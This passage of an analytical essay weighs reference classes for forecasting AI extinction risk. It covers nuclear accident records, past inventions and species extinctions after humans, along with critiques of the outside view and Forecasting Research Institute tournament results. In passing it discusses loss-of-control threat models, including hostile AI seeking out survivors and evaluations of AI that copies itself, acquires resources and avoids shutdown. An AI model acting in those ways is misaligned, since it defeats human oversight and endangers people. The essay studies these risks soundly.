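Deterrence does not prevent mistakes. Bunn points out that it makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine, but that past crises show the danger of accidents, false information and unauthorized orders. Engineering and procedure may explain why such mistakes have not led to catastrophe. Williams and colleagues count at least 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons in the second half of the twentieth century, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. That is encouraging, but by the rule of three the chance of an explosion per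 accident could still have been as high as 9%. Careful engineering could also help with AI systems that stay under their developers' control, and developers can test software far more often than anyone can rehearse a nuclear war. It would help much less with models that anyone can download and alter.

Moral restraint seems less likely to carry over to AI. Many people regard any use of a nuclear weapon as unthinkable, but hundreds of millions use AI every day, so a taboo could cover only particular uses, such as making biological weapons. Even the nuclear taboo may be fragile. Participants in the Carnegie workshops generally agreed that, if an enemy used a nuclear weapon first, the wish to preserve the taboo would probably have little influence on the American response.

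The small number of decision-makers has probably also helped prevent nuclear catastrophe. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and only a few people in each can order their use. If dangerous AI spreads widely, the nuclear rate will be too low an estimate of its risk, even if each user is as cautious as a head of state.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 may be partly due to luck, which won't protect anyone in future. Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war. A forecaster who accepts this guess should raise her estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons before considering what it implies for AI.

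The low ratio of extinction to catastrophe may not carry over to AI either. People on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war because no government has a reason to target them and the fighting would end. A contagious pathogen could reach them without anyone aiming it, and a hostile AI system that wanted no survivors might search for them. Someone who expects AI to cause harm mainly through wars between states can reasonably keep a ratio between one in 54 and one in 15, but anyone mainly worried about engineered pandemics or loss of control needs a new estimate, for which the nuclear record is almost no help.

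## How much does the estimate change with the class?

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) puts the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on which past cases a forecaster uses and how she combines them. As far as he knew, nobody had tried to collect reference classes for the dangers of AGI before. The study won a second prize in an AI essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, but he calls it a rough, non-academic exercise and warns readers not to treat it as the last word. He shows his working, so readers can see which judgments change the estimate and by how much.

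### Five classes and two kinds of average

Freitas-Groff looked for classes of events that the arrival of superhuman AGI might plausibly belong to, then estimated how often a very bad outcome happened in each. These are his figures for the first 50 years after such a system exists.

| Class | Outcome | Lowest to highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Another species dies out | 0 to 67% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
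| Threatening inventions | Humanity dies out | 0.6% to 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Consumer products | A serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 8 billion people die | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% | (see below) |
| Known extinction threats | Humanity dies out | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

An arithmetic mean is the ordinary kind: multiply each estimate by its weight and add up the results. A geometric mean averages orders of magnitude instead. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 0.01% is about 0.5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%. (Freitas-Groff averages odds rather than probabilities, which makes little difference when the numbers are small. His geometric mean for AI systems so far is higher than the highest estimate in that class, so it must contain an error, and the table leaves it out.)

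He began with equal weights, reduced them where two estimates largely overlapped, and occasionally favoured a class because the case for it seemed strong. Overall, he gave the most weight to newly dominant species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the rest. The overall arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean about 0.03%, so the choice of average alone changes the answer more than a hundredfold. Most of the 4% must come from newly dominant species, because the class with the next largest weight adds almost nothing.

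All of these figures assume that somebody builds superhuman AGI. A forecaster who thinks there is only a 50% chance of that should halve them.

### Inventions that did not end the world

Nuclear weapons and electricity both fit most naturally in the class of past inventions. To build this class, Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked those for which he could describe how they might have risked something like extinction. None of them caused it, so he used the Jeffreys prior to estimate a probability from zero occurrences. The same prior gave the yearly rate of 0.6% for nuclear catastrophe.

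The forecaster again starts with half an event in one imaginary trial, here half an extinction in one imaginary invention. After *n* real cases without an extinction, she has half an extinction in *n* + 1 cases, so her estimate for the next case is:

0.5 / (*n* + 1) = 1 / (2*n* + 2)

The Jeffreys prior is a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.5. Each case without an extinction adds 1 to the second parameter. The mean of a beta distribution is the first parameter divided by the sum of the two, so after *n* such cases it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 + *n*), which is the same result.

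The table applies this formula to four classes, and adds the uniform and sceptical priors for comparison. (The sceptical prior starts with one extinction in a thousand imaginary cases.)

| Class | Cases | Jeffreys | Uniform | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons alone | 1 | 25% | 33% | 0.1% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5% | 9% | 0.1% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 2% | 4% | 0.1% |
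| Individual threatening inventions | 81 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.09% |

The rows with 9 and 81 cases match Freitas-Groff's own results. He got 5% by grouping the threatening inventions into fairly distinct categories, and 0.6% by counting each invention separately. He also estimated the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks. Applying that share to the past gave 6.3%, which implies about seven cases.

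The row with 24 cases comes from *Economic Transformations* (2005), not his study. In the book, the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The list is convenient because they compiled it with economic growth in mind, so they can't have chosen the technologies to make AI look safe or dangerous.

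Whether 9 or 81 is the better count depends on how separate the dangers were. If ten successive explosives were all dangerous for the same reason, the tenth added little new evidence, and it makes sense to count all ten as one case. If each invention could have gone wrong in its own way, it makes sense to count them separately. Most lists contain some of both, so the number of independent cases is probably somewhere in between.

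### Why a narrow class looks dangerous

The table's estimate for weapon-like technologies (25%) is about twelve times its estimate for general-purpose ones (2%) because the classes contain different numbers of cases. The formula takes no account of what the technologies do, so the difference doesn't show that weapon-like technologies are twelve times as dangerous. With no cases, the Jeffreys prior gives 50%. One case without an extinction lowers that to 25%, and 24 such cases lower it to 2%, whatever the technologies are.

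The 25% estimate is high because one case is very little evidence. Adding chemical and biological weapons to the class would lower the estimate to 12.5%, although nothing about AI or nuclear weapons would have changed. Grouping nuclear weapons with the 24 general-purpose technologies would give 1.9%.

Freitas-Groff also calculated an upper limit, the extinction rate at which there would be only a 1% chance of seeing no extinctions in *n* cases. That rate is about 40% for nine cases and 5.5% for 81. The same method gives 17% for the 24 general-purpose technologies and 99% for nuclear weapons alone, because a single case without extinction rules out almost no rates.

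As with the nuclear record, the evidence barely changes the sceptical prior, so someone who starts at 0.1% and someone who starts at 50% would still disagree after seeing the table.

The formula also gives the same estimate for every outcome that has never happened. No general-purpose technology has caused extinction, and none has killed 10% of humanity within five years, so the 24 cases give 2% for both. But extinction is much harder to bring about, so its probability must be lower. Nuclear forecasts imply that between one in 54 and one in 15 catastrophes would end in extinction. If the same ratios apply to AI and the chance of a catastrophe is 2%, the chance of extinction is between about 0.04% and 0.13%, though those ratios may be too low for AI.

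Any observer was also bound to find a record without extinctions, since nobody would be left to record one. Most people would survive a catastrophe, so the absence of catastrophes is better evidence than the absence of extinctions, though philosophers disagree about how much difference this makes.

Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimate from inventions as something like an upper bound, because it starts from even odds and leaves out other relevant facts, such as the hundreds of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

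### Humans as the precedent

People who worry about superhuman AI often point out that gorillas' survival now depends on human choices because humans are cleverer. Freitas-Groff turned this analogy into a reference class by asking how many other species die out when a much more capable one appears.

The estimate is very high if the class includes only humans. About half of all megafauna species (very large animals such as mammoths) died out in the period after humans reached them, as did 67% of megafauna genera, the broader groups to which species belong. But that class has only one member, so Freitas-Groff added other animals that might count as intelligent and, as far as he knew, had not driven any species to extinction.

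| Newly capable species | Species in the class | Average share of megafauna species lost |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 50% |
| Great apes | 8 | 6.3% |
| Primates | 450 | 0.1% |

The estimate falls by a factor of 450 as the class grows from humans alone to 450 primate species. Which class to use depends on what made humans dangerous. If it was intelligence in general, the harmlessness of chimpanzees is reassuring. But if it was something only humans have, such as the ability to accumulate technology, the other 449 species provide almost no evidence about AI.

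Freitas-Groff also considered animals that people introduced to islands, since these bring new abilities to a place suddenly, as AI might. Each new mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while each new plant-eating mammal had no measurable effect.

The human case also bears on the argument about slow diffusion. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. A plausible explanation is that African and Eurasian animals had time to adapt as humans gradually became better hunters. If so, the danger from AI may depend heavily on how quickly it improves. But gradual change helps only those who can adapt, and some African and Eurasian species still died out.

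The fate of other human species after *Homo sapiens* appeared may be a closer precedent, because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for much the same resources. A reader suggested this in the comments on the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. Freitas-Groff replied that *Homo sapiens* had perhaps driven one of about 18 human species, the Neanderthals, to extinction. That would be a rate of about 6%. But he thought the evidence was too unclear to include, partly because climate change may have caused most of the extinctions and some groups interbred with *Homo sapiens* instead of dying out.

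### Asteroids, recalled cars and past disasters

The lowest estimates come from comparing AI with threats such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks, for which researchers have calculated, at least roughly, the chance of human extinction. Freitas-Groff compares AI with these threats because people argue that superhuman AI could also cause extinction, and because killing every human is difficult whatever the cause. He still expects this class to give too low an estimate for AI, because an AI system with goals, unlike an asteroid, could set out to kill survivors.

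Nuclear war is also in this class. Freitas-Groff uses the Global Challenges Foundation's estimate of a 1 in 2 million chance per year of a nuclear war that ends human life or permanently destroys civilization, which comes to about 0.0025% over 50 years. A forecaster who instead counts nuclear weapons as a single invention and applies the Jeffreys prior gets 25%, which is ten thousand times higher. That method uses almost no information, but the lower figure depends on a model of nuclear war that may be wrong. Comparing AI with nuclear weapons is therefore not enough on its own to produce either figure.

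For consumer products, the estimate can depend heavily on how the outcome is defined. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of American car models within 50 years of production. Freitas-Groff puts the chance that a defect in meat kills the person who eats it at about 1 in 5 billion. He includes both figures because he wasn't sure whether a fault in superhuman AI would be more like a recall or a death. If any serious fault in such a system would kill everyone, the recall figure is the relevant one. He considers this class one of the least informative.

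He considers AI systems so far an even worse class for estimating extinction risk. At the time of his study, a public database of AI incidents contained at most a few dozen in which people had died. Extrapolating from those numbers to 8 billion deaths gives an annual probability of zero with one standard statistical curve, and up to about 1 in 10,000 with another that allows for more extreme events. None of the curves fitted the data well.

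A forecaster interested in catastrophe rather than extinction could also use past disasters of every kind as the class. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* estimates that disasters with a 10% death rate happen about once in five centuries. If that rate continued, the chance of at least one between 2027 and 2100 would be about 14%. Only part of that 14% would involve AI. The essay also cautions that the apparent rate jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, probably because people kept better records.

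The same study also estimates what share of humanity's resources superhuman AI might come to control. Its precedents for this include the land humans have taken from other animals and the wealth governments and companies hold. The averages are between 16% and 26%, far above those for extinction. In the forum discussion, Freitas-Groff explained that this share measures how much of the future would depend on what AI systems do, and that people might still be in charge of them. Even so, a forecaster who counts only deaths could miss the more likely bad outcome.

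### Averaging two classes

Suppose a forecaster gives 30% weight to a class that implies a 4% chance of extinction, and 70% to a class that implies 0.1%. (The numbers are illustrative, though 4% is close to the average for threatening inventions.) The two methods give:

- Arithmetic: 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 0.1% = 1.27%
- Geometric: 0.04^0.3 × 0.001^0.7 = about 0.003, or 0.3%

Each average is right for a different question. The arithmetic average is correct if exactly one of the classes gives the true rate and the forecaster doesn't know which. For example, if a mushroom is equally likely to be a species that kills 40% of the people who eat it or one that kills one in a million, the chance that eating it would be fatal is 20%. The geometric average is less than 0.1%, which greatly understates the risk.

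The geometric average is better suited to combining people's overall judgments. Suppose two doctors examine the same patient, and one puts the risk of a stroke at 10% and the other at 0.1%. Each number is a judgment that already allows for the doctor being mistaken, rather than a hypothesis that must be right or wrong, and the geometric average of 1% is a reasonable compromise. In tests on real forecasts, geometric averaging has often done better than arithmetic averaging.

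Choosing between reference classes is usually more like the mushroom example, because the forecaster is unsure which past cases AI resembles. She should therefore generally use the arithmetic average. In a geometric average, one tiny number can also overwhelm all the others. Freitas-Groff's list of extinction threats includes the collapse of the vacuum of space, with a yearly chance below 1 in 10^660. Including that number unchanged would have made the geometric average practically zero. To avoid this, he replaces zeros with the next smallest estimate.

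With arithmetic averaging, the riskier class largely determines the estimate. In the example, it contributes 1.2 of the 1.27 percentage points, despite having less than half the weight. Cutting the safer class's figure from 0.1% to zero would lower the estimate only to 1.2%, while doubling the riskier class's figure to 8% would raise it to 2.47%. The estimate is just as sensitive to the weight on the riskier class.

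| Weight on the 4% class | Arithmetic average | Geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

Even a forecaster who is 90% sure of the safer class ends up at about 0.5%, five times the figure for that class alone.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. A very small risk estimate is therefore suspect if the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the estimate itself. The paper's test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth.

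The same reasoning applies to the 0.005% estimate from known extinction threats. If there is a 10% chance that AI doesn't belong in that class, and the risk is 4% if it doesn't, the overall estimate is about 0.4%, or about 80 times the original.

But anyone can abuse this reasoning to raise the estimate by proposing a frightening class. Giving 5% weight to megafauna genera, 67% of which died out, would add more than three percentage points. A forecaster therefore needs a positive reason to think AI might behave like the members of a class before giving that class even a small weight.

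### Is any reference class legitimate?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a normal technology, reject estimates based on any reference class. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that AI extinction has no such class because it is "an event like no other". They consider how well past cases support an estimate to be a matter of degree. Past tosses are an excellent guide to a coin, and past accidents are good enough for car insurers, whose estimates might vary by about 20% with the data they use. International politics is harder to predict this way, and they consider extinction from AI harder still. In their view, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no evidence about the main things a forecaster needs to know, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether they will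 lose control of it.

They accept one estimate of extinction risk, the one for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can use them to estimate how often large ones happen, and can calculate the damage from physics. There is no similar rule connecting small AI accidents to large ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good track record on other questions wouldn't help much. They imagine a forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who is just as good except that she never goes below 1%, so she greatly exaggerates the probability of very rare events. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. A track record therefore can't show whether someone who says 1% is more accurate than someone who says one in a million.

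This is a strong argument against treating any figure in this literature as a measurement, but a weaker one for assuming that the risk is low. One reader commented beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. If nobody can estimate the risk, then Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They had already argued in the essay that people who want to restrict others' freedom have the burden of proof, but this is a principle about government and has no bearing on how large the risk is.

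The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the outside view from the opposite direction, since he thinks the danger is great. In *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, he accepts that past cases are an excellent guide to some things. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but actually finished one day before it. When asked about the past, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline. Their predictions would have been more accurate if they had relied on that experience and ignored their plans.

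Yudkowsky compares such predictions to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many like it. They work because the new essay is about as similar to the old essays as the old essays are to one another. He doubts that an AI system that improves itself would resemble past cases that closely. One commentator grouped predictions of such AI with past prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly all failed. The economist Robin Hanson compared such AI to the arrival of farming and industry, and forecast an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would compare it to the origin of life. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis", and he would rather reason about causes, even if that yields only vague predictions.

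Yudkowsky also complains that people use the outside view to end arguments, by treating any further detail as an excuse. Hanson answered that he had gone on debating the details for years, and that the inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He said the important thing is how well grounded a forecaster's categories are. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually try to stop the conversation, but maintained that he had done so in one post.

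Choosing a class also requires some prior idea of what makes two events similar. *Multitudinous outside views* suggests that every outside view may therefore rest on an inside view. That is true of the library as well as of AI. The town council had to decide that libraries were a sensible group before it could count any overruns. But it could check that decision against dozens of later buildings, and nobody can do that for superhuman AI.

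Freitas-Groff replies that reference classes are only a starting point. He finds the complaint about tennis informative but not "all that damning", because some classes are more plausible than others and the spread of their figures suggests a reasonable range. Comparing classes also shows which one a person has to rely on to reach a very high or very low estimate. He said in the forum discussion that his own final estimates were all higher than the priors in his study.

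### What a forecaster can still use

One practical test, suggested by Yudkowsky's barrel, is whether AI differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another. The answer can depend on what is being forecast. AI seems reasonably similar to electricity and computing in how long companies take to reorganize around it. But it is a poor match for every earlier invention when the question is whether people might lose control of the technology itself, because none of them could pursue aims of its own. A forecaster can therefore use base rates for some steps of an argument about AI but not for others.

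The classes also make extreme estimates harder to defend. Of the figures Freitas-Groff collected for extinction, only those for humans and the megafauna are near or above 50%, apart from the rate of car recalls, which isn't really a measure of extinction. Anyone who thinks extinction is more likely than not must either rely on that one precedent or have strong reasons specific to AI. At the other end, a forecaster who uses arithmetic averaging can stay below 0.1% only if she gives at most 2.5% weight to a class that implies 4%, so she would need to be almost certain that AI isn't like the more dangerous cases.

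The contrast between nuclear weapons and general-purpose technologies has the weakest support. The estimate is 25% for nuclear weapons and 2% for general-purpose technologies because the first list has one entry and the second has 24. The gap disappears when both comparisons use the same list. To argue that nuclear weapons imply a higher risk from AI than electricity does, a forecaster has to show differences in how the two technologies cause harm and in what has limited that harm.

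## Do forecasters disagree about AI because they choose different classes?

Forecasters disagree about AI partly because they choose different classes, but the choice between nuclear weapons and general-purpose technologies probably explains little of the disagreement. The best evidence comes from two studies in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked people with very different estimates of AI risk to explain their views to each other. The participants argued mostly about what AI systems will be able to do, what goals the systems will have and how people will respond. When they cited history, they rarely used nuclear weapons as a precedent.

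### The tournament's AI forecasts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which also produced the nuclear forecasts, had 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. (Hadshar's write-up of the AI results with the institute swaps the two numbers, but that can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.) The experts included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study threats to humanity in general. Only about 30 of them answered as AI experts.

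The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Over four stages, participants refined their forecasts and written explanations with help from teammates, and the institute gave prizes for good explanations. Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to reward accuracy, so for the long-range questions the organisers asked each participant to predict what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast, and gave higher scores to those who came closest. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at this "reciprocal scoring" also forecast the near future more accurately, but nobody knows whether the same is true of the distant future.

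These were the median forecasts for AI.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is almost six times the superforecasters', and their estimate for extinction from AI is eight times as high. For a nuclear catastrophe, the experts' estimate is only twice as high.

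Participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to give lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100 and 0.24% for extinction, close to the superforecasters' figures, but that group was only five people. Superforecasters, for their part, scored well because they predicted other superforecasters well, and they are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the lower estimates are right.

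### Fewer catastrophes but more extinctions

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The last column below divides their median for catastrophe by their median for extinction. (The pathogen figures come from a separate survey after the tournament.)

| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophes that end in extinction |
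|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 1 in 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1 in 54 |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1 in 80 |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 1 in 560 |

If the superforecasters had treated AI as one more weapon, they would presumably have given it a ratio of extinctions to catastrophes like that of nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens. At one extinction in 54 catastrophes, their extinction estimate for AI would have been about 0.04%, a tenth of what they gave. They seem to have thought that AI could kill in a way that weapons can't. Their estimate may instead be higher because people find it hard to give small enough numbers for very unlikely events, but the same forecasters gave such numbers for nuclear weapons.

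The teams' written reasons suggest what they thought was different. Many participants doubted that anything could reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. Another argued that an AI system fighting its human rivals would have no more reason to kill remote villagers than to exterminate raccoons. Other participants thought that AI might change the whole planet for its own purposes, such as by cooling the climate to suit its computers or removing oxygen from the air to stop metal from corroding. Such a change would kill even people on remote islands, and no system would have to look for them.

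The comparison with electricity doesn't produce these numbers either, because nothing in electricity's record suggests that one catastrophe in six would leave almost no survivors. The superforecasters gave low estimates for AI, but they don't appear to have simply copied them from an earlier technology's record.

### What the teams argued about

Hadshar groups the teams' arguments about AI under six questions:

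- Will anyone develop sufficiently advanced AI in time?
- Would it have a way to kill that many people?
- Would it have a reason to?
- Would it emerge suddenly?
- Would its goals conflict with ours?
- Would people give it power?

None of these is about which earlier technology AI resembles. Nuclear weapons appear, but as something AI might set off. One team feared that armed forces would use AI in strategic planning without properly understanding it, making nuclear war more likely.

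The teams used history in other ways. One cited the base rate to argue that an event killing at least a tenth of humanity is very improbable. Others noted that enthusiasts had wrongly predicted human-level AI before, which treats past AI predictions as the reference class. Participants who expected faster progress replied that recent advances had often come sooner than experts predicted. Disagreement about the track record of forecasts can matter a great deal, but it is separate from the question of whether to compare AI to nuclear weapons or to general-purpose technologies.

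The teams' written reasons are only indirect evidence of what caused the gap. Each team wrote its reasons jointly, and people often leave out the assumption they started from because it seems too obvious to mention. Some participants may have classed AI as ordinary software, and others as a new kind of danger, without writing that down.

### Assuming that general AI arrives

A more direct test is to have both groups assume the same future and see whether their estimates converge. After the tournament, the institute asked participants how likely human extinction would be by 2100 if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The definition required cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation. The institute also asked how likely extinction would be if, instead, the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year by 2070.

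| Assumption | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.225% | 2% |
| General AI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Growth above 15% in a year by 2070 | 1% | 3% |

(The first row differs from the tournament's main results because it includes only people who answered the later survey.)

The experts and superforecasters disagreed mostly about what would happen after general AI arrives, rather than when it will arrive. When both groups assumed its arrival, the experts' estimate was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, and the difference in percentage points grew.

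The assumption of rapid growth comes closer to testing the comparison with electricity, since growth of 15% a year would be impossible if AI spread as slowly as electric motors did. This assumption cut the ratio between the groups to three, so different expectations about diffusion may account for a larger share of the gap. But some forecasters regard such growth as a sign that people have kept AI under control, which might explain why the experts worried less about rapid growth than about general AI. Only about 23 experts answered, so replacing a few of them could have changed the result.

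### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Critics of the tournament suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other properly, so in April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a smaller group and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results and later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis*. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended many of them.

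The participants read background material, debated on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Their main task was to find cruxes, which were questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse so deep that humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes.

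Over the two months, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could describe the other's arguments much as the other side did, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Some of the movement was unrelated to the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4.

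These are the median answers to some of the questions.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in a year by 2070 | 2% | 43% |
| Evaluators conclude by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 25% |
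| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Both groups expected very capable AI this century, so the sceptics' low estimates do not depend on doubts that anyone will build it. They differed far more about how quickly it would change the world. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% from the concerned group.

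Every concerned participant forecast faster economic growth than every sceptic. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked how such growth would affect the risk, the answers did not follow the same division. Ten of the 22 participants thought it would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make one less likely, and four expected no change. The disagreement is therefore less like the argument over electricity than it first appears, and persuading the sceptics that AI will spread quickly would not necessarily make them more worried.

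One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, reducing the expected difference between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If the evaluators did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but that sceptic thought such a finding very unlikely. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of ever rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole of the original estimate.

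### Slow change or a cleverer species

The researchers' account of where each side began is the clearest sign that the choice of class matters. They report that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. One of the six participants who lowered their estimates did so after learning more about how common these extinctions were, so a base rate changed at least one forecast.

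The researchers' list of the historical classes that participants mentioned does not include nuclear weapons. The list does include the Industrial Revolution, economic growth after earlier new technologies, extinctions after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, and past scares about technology, such as the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Some sceptics expected AI to remain a tool and to affect the world much as the internet has. The debate therefore included comparisons with general-purpose technologies, but the competing comparison was with the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans.

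Many concerned participants did not want to rely on any reference class. One said that reference classes are less useful for this question than they usually are in forecasting, and preferred to argue from the details. So the two sides disagreed about how far to trust the outside view as well as which past cases to use. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

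The sceptics' estimates for different periods also fit the assumption of slow change. When asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, including large falls in population or well-being, they gave 7.6% for the period before 2100, 12% for the following century and 20% for the eight centuries after that. The concerned group gave 35%, 3% and 1%. Many sceptics were therefore not confident that AI would turn out well, but they expected any disaster to take much longer.

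### Who has to prove what

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought this of the claim that humans would continue to live safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

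One concerned participant said that sceptics tend to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people tend to multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive. Suppose each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance. The first method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the second about 97%. Both calculations are correct, so the answer depends on which outcome the forecaster treats as the default.

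A reference class can supply that default. Someone who thinks of the many inventions humanity has survived will look for the steps that could lead to disaster, while someone who thinks of what happened to other species will look for the steps that could prevent it. The choice of class can therefore greatly influence even people who never calculate a base rate.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary disagreed about whether the burden of proof was fair. One argued that the concerned side had to use long theoretical arguments because it was predicting a break with history, while the sceptics could point out that nothing of the kind had ever happened. Another thought this was probably true but did not justify the long arguments, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong. This reader added that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting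 records is evidence against it.

The second reader's point is a good reason to distrust a 20% estimate that depends on a single chain of reasoning, but it doesn't justify an estimate near zero. A burden of proof is a rule for deciding who wins a debate when the evidence is poor, but a forecaster still has to give a probability.

### How much of the gap could class choice explain?

The final medians in the 2023 study, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 170. Even with the Jeffreys prior, switching from general-purpose technologies to nuclear weapons raises the estimate only about twelvefold, which is far too little to explain the gap. To reach 0.12% from either class, a forecaster needs a low prior or separate reasons to think extinction would be hard to cause.

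Past extinctions could make a much larger difference. A forecaster who gives 30% weight to the megafauna genera, 67% of which went extinct, gets 20% from that class alone. To stay at 0.12%, she would have to give it less than 0.2% weight. Disagreement about this precedent could therefore account for the whole gap, though it may not. Participants also gave many specific reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone and the chance that governments would act in time.

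Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest another reason why neither side in the tournament persuaded the other. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where forecasts could not soon be proved wrong. They support this with the finding that the participants most concerned about AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

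This explanation is plausible, but the pattern could also be reasonable, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should expect little harm by 2030. The sceptics may have been just as reluctant to change their minds. In the 2023 study, the most informative question for them was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The concerned group would have learned a good deal if five named alignment researchers had become less worried, while the median sceptic would have ignored it. Each side seems to rely partly on the judgment of people it already trusts, which has no direct connection with whether it compares AI to nuclear weapons or to electricity.

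### The forecasters underestimated AI progress

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compares these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

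| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
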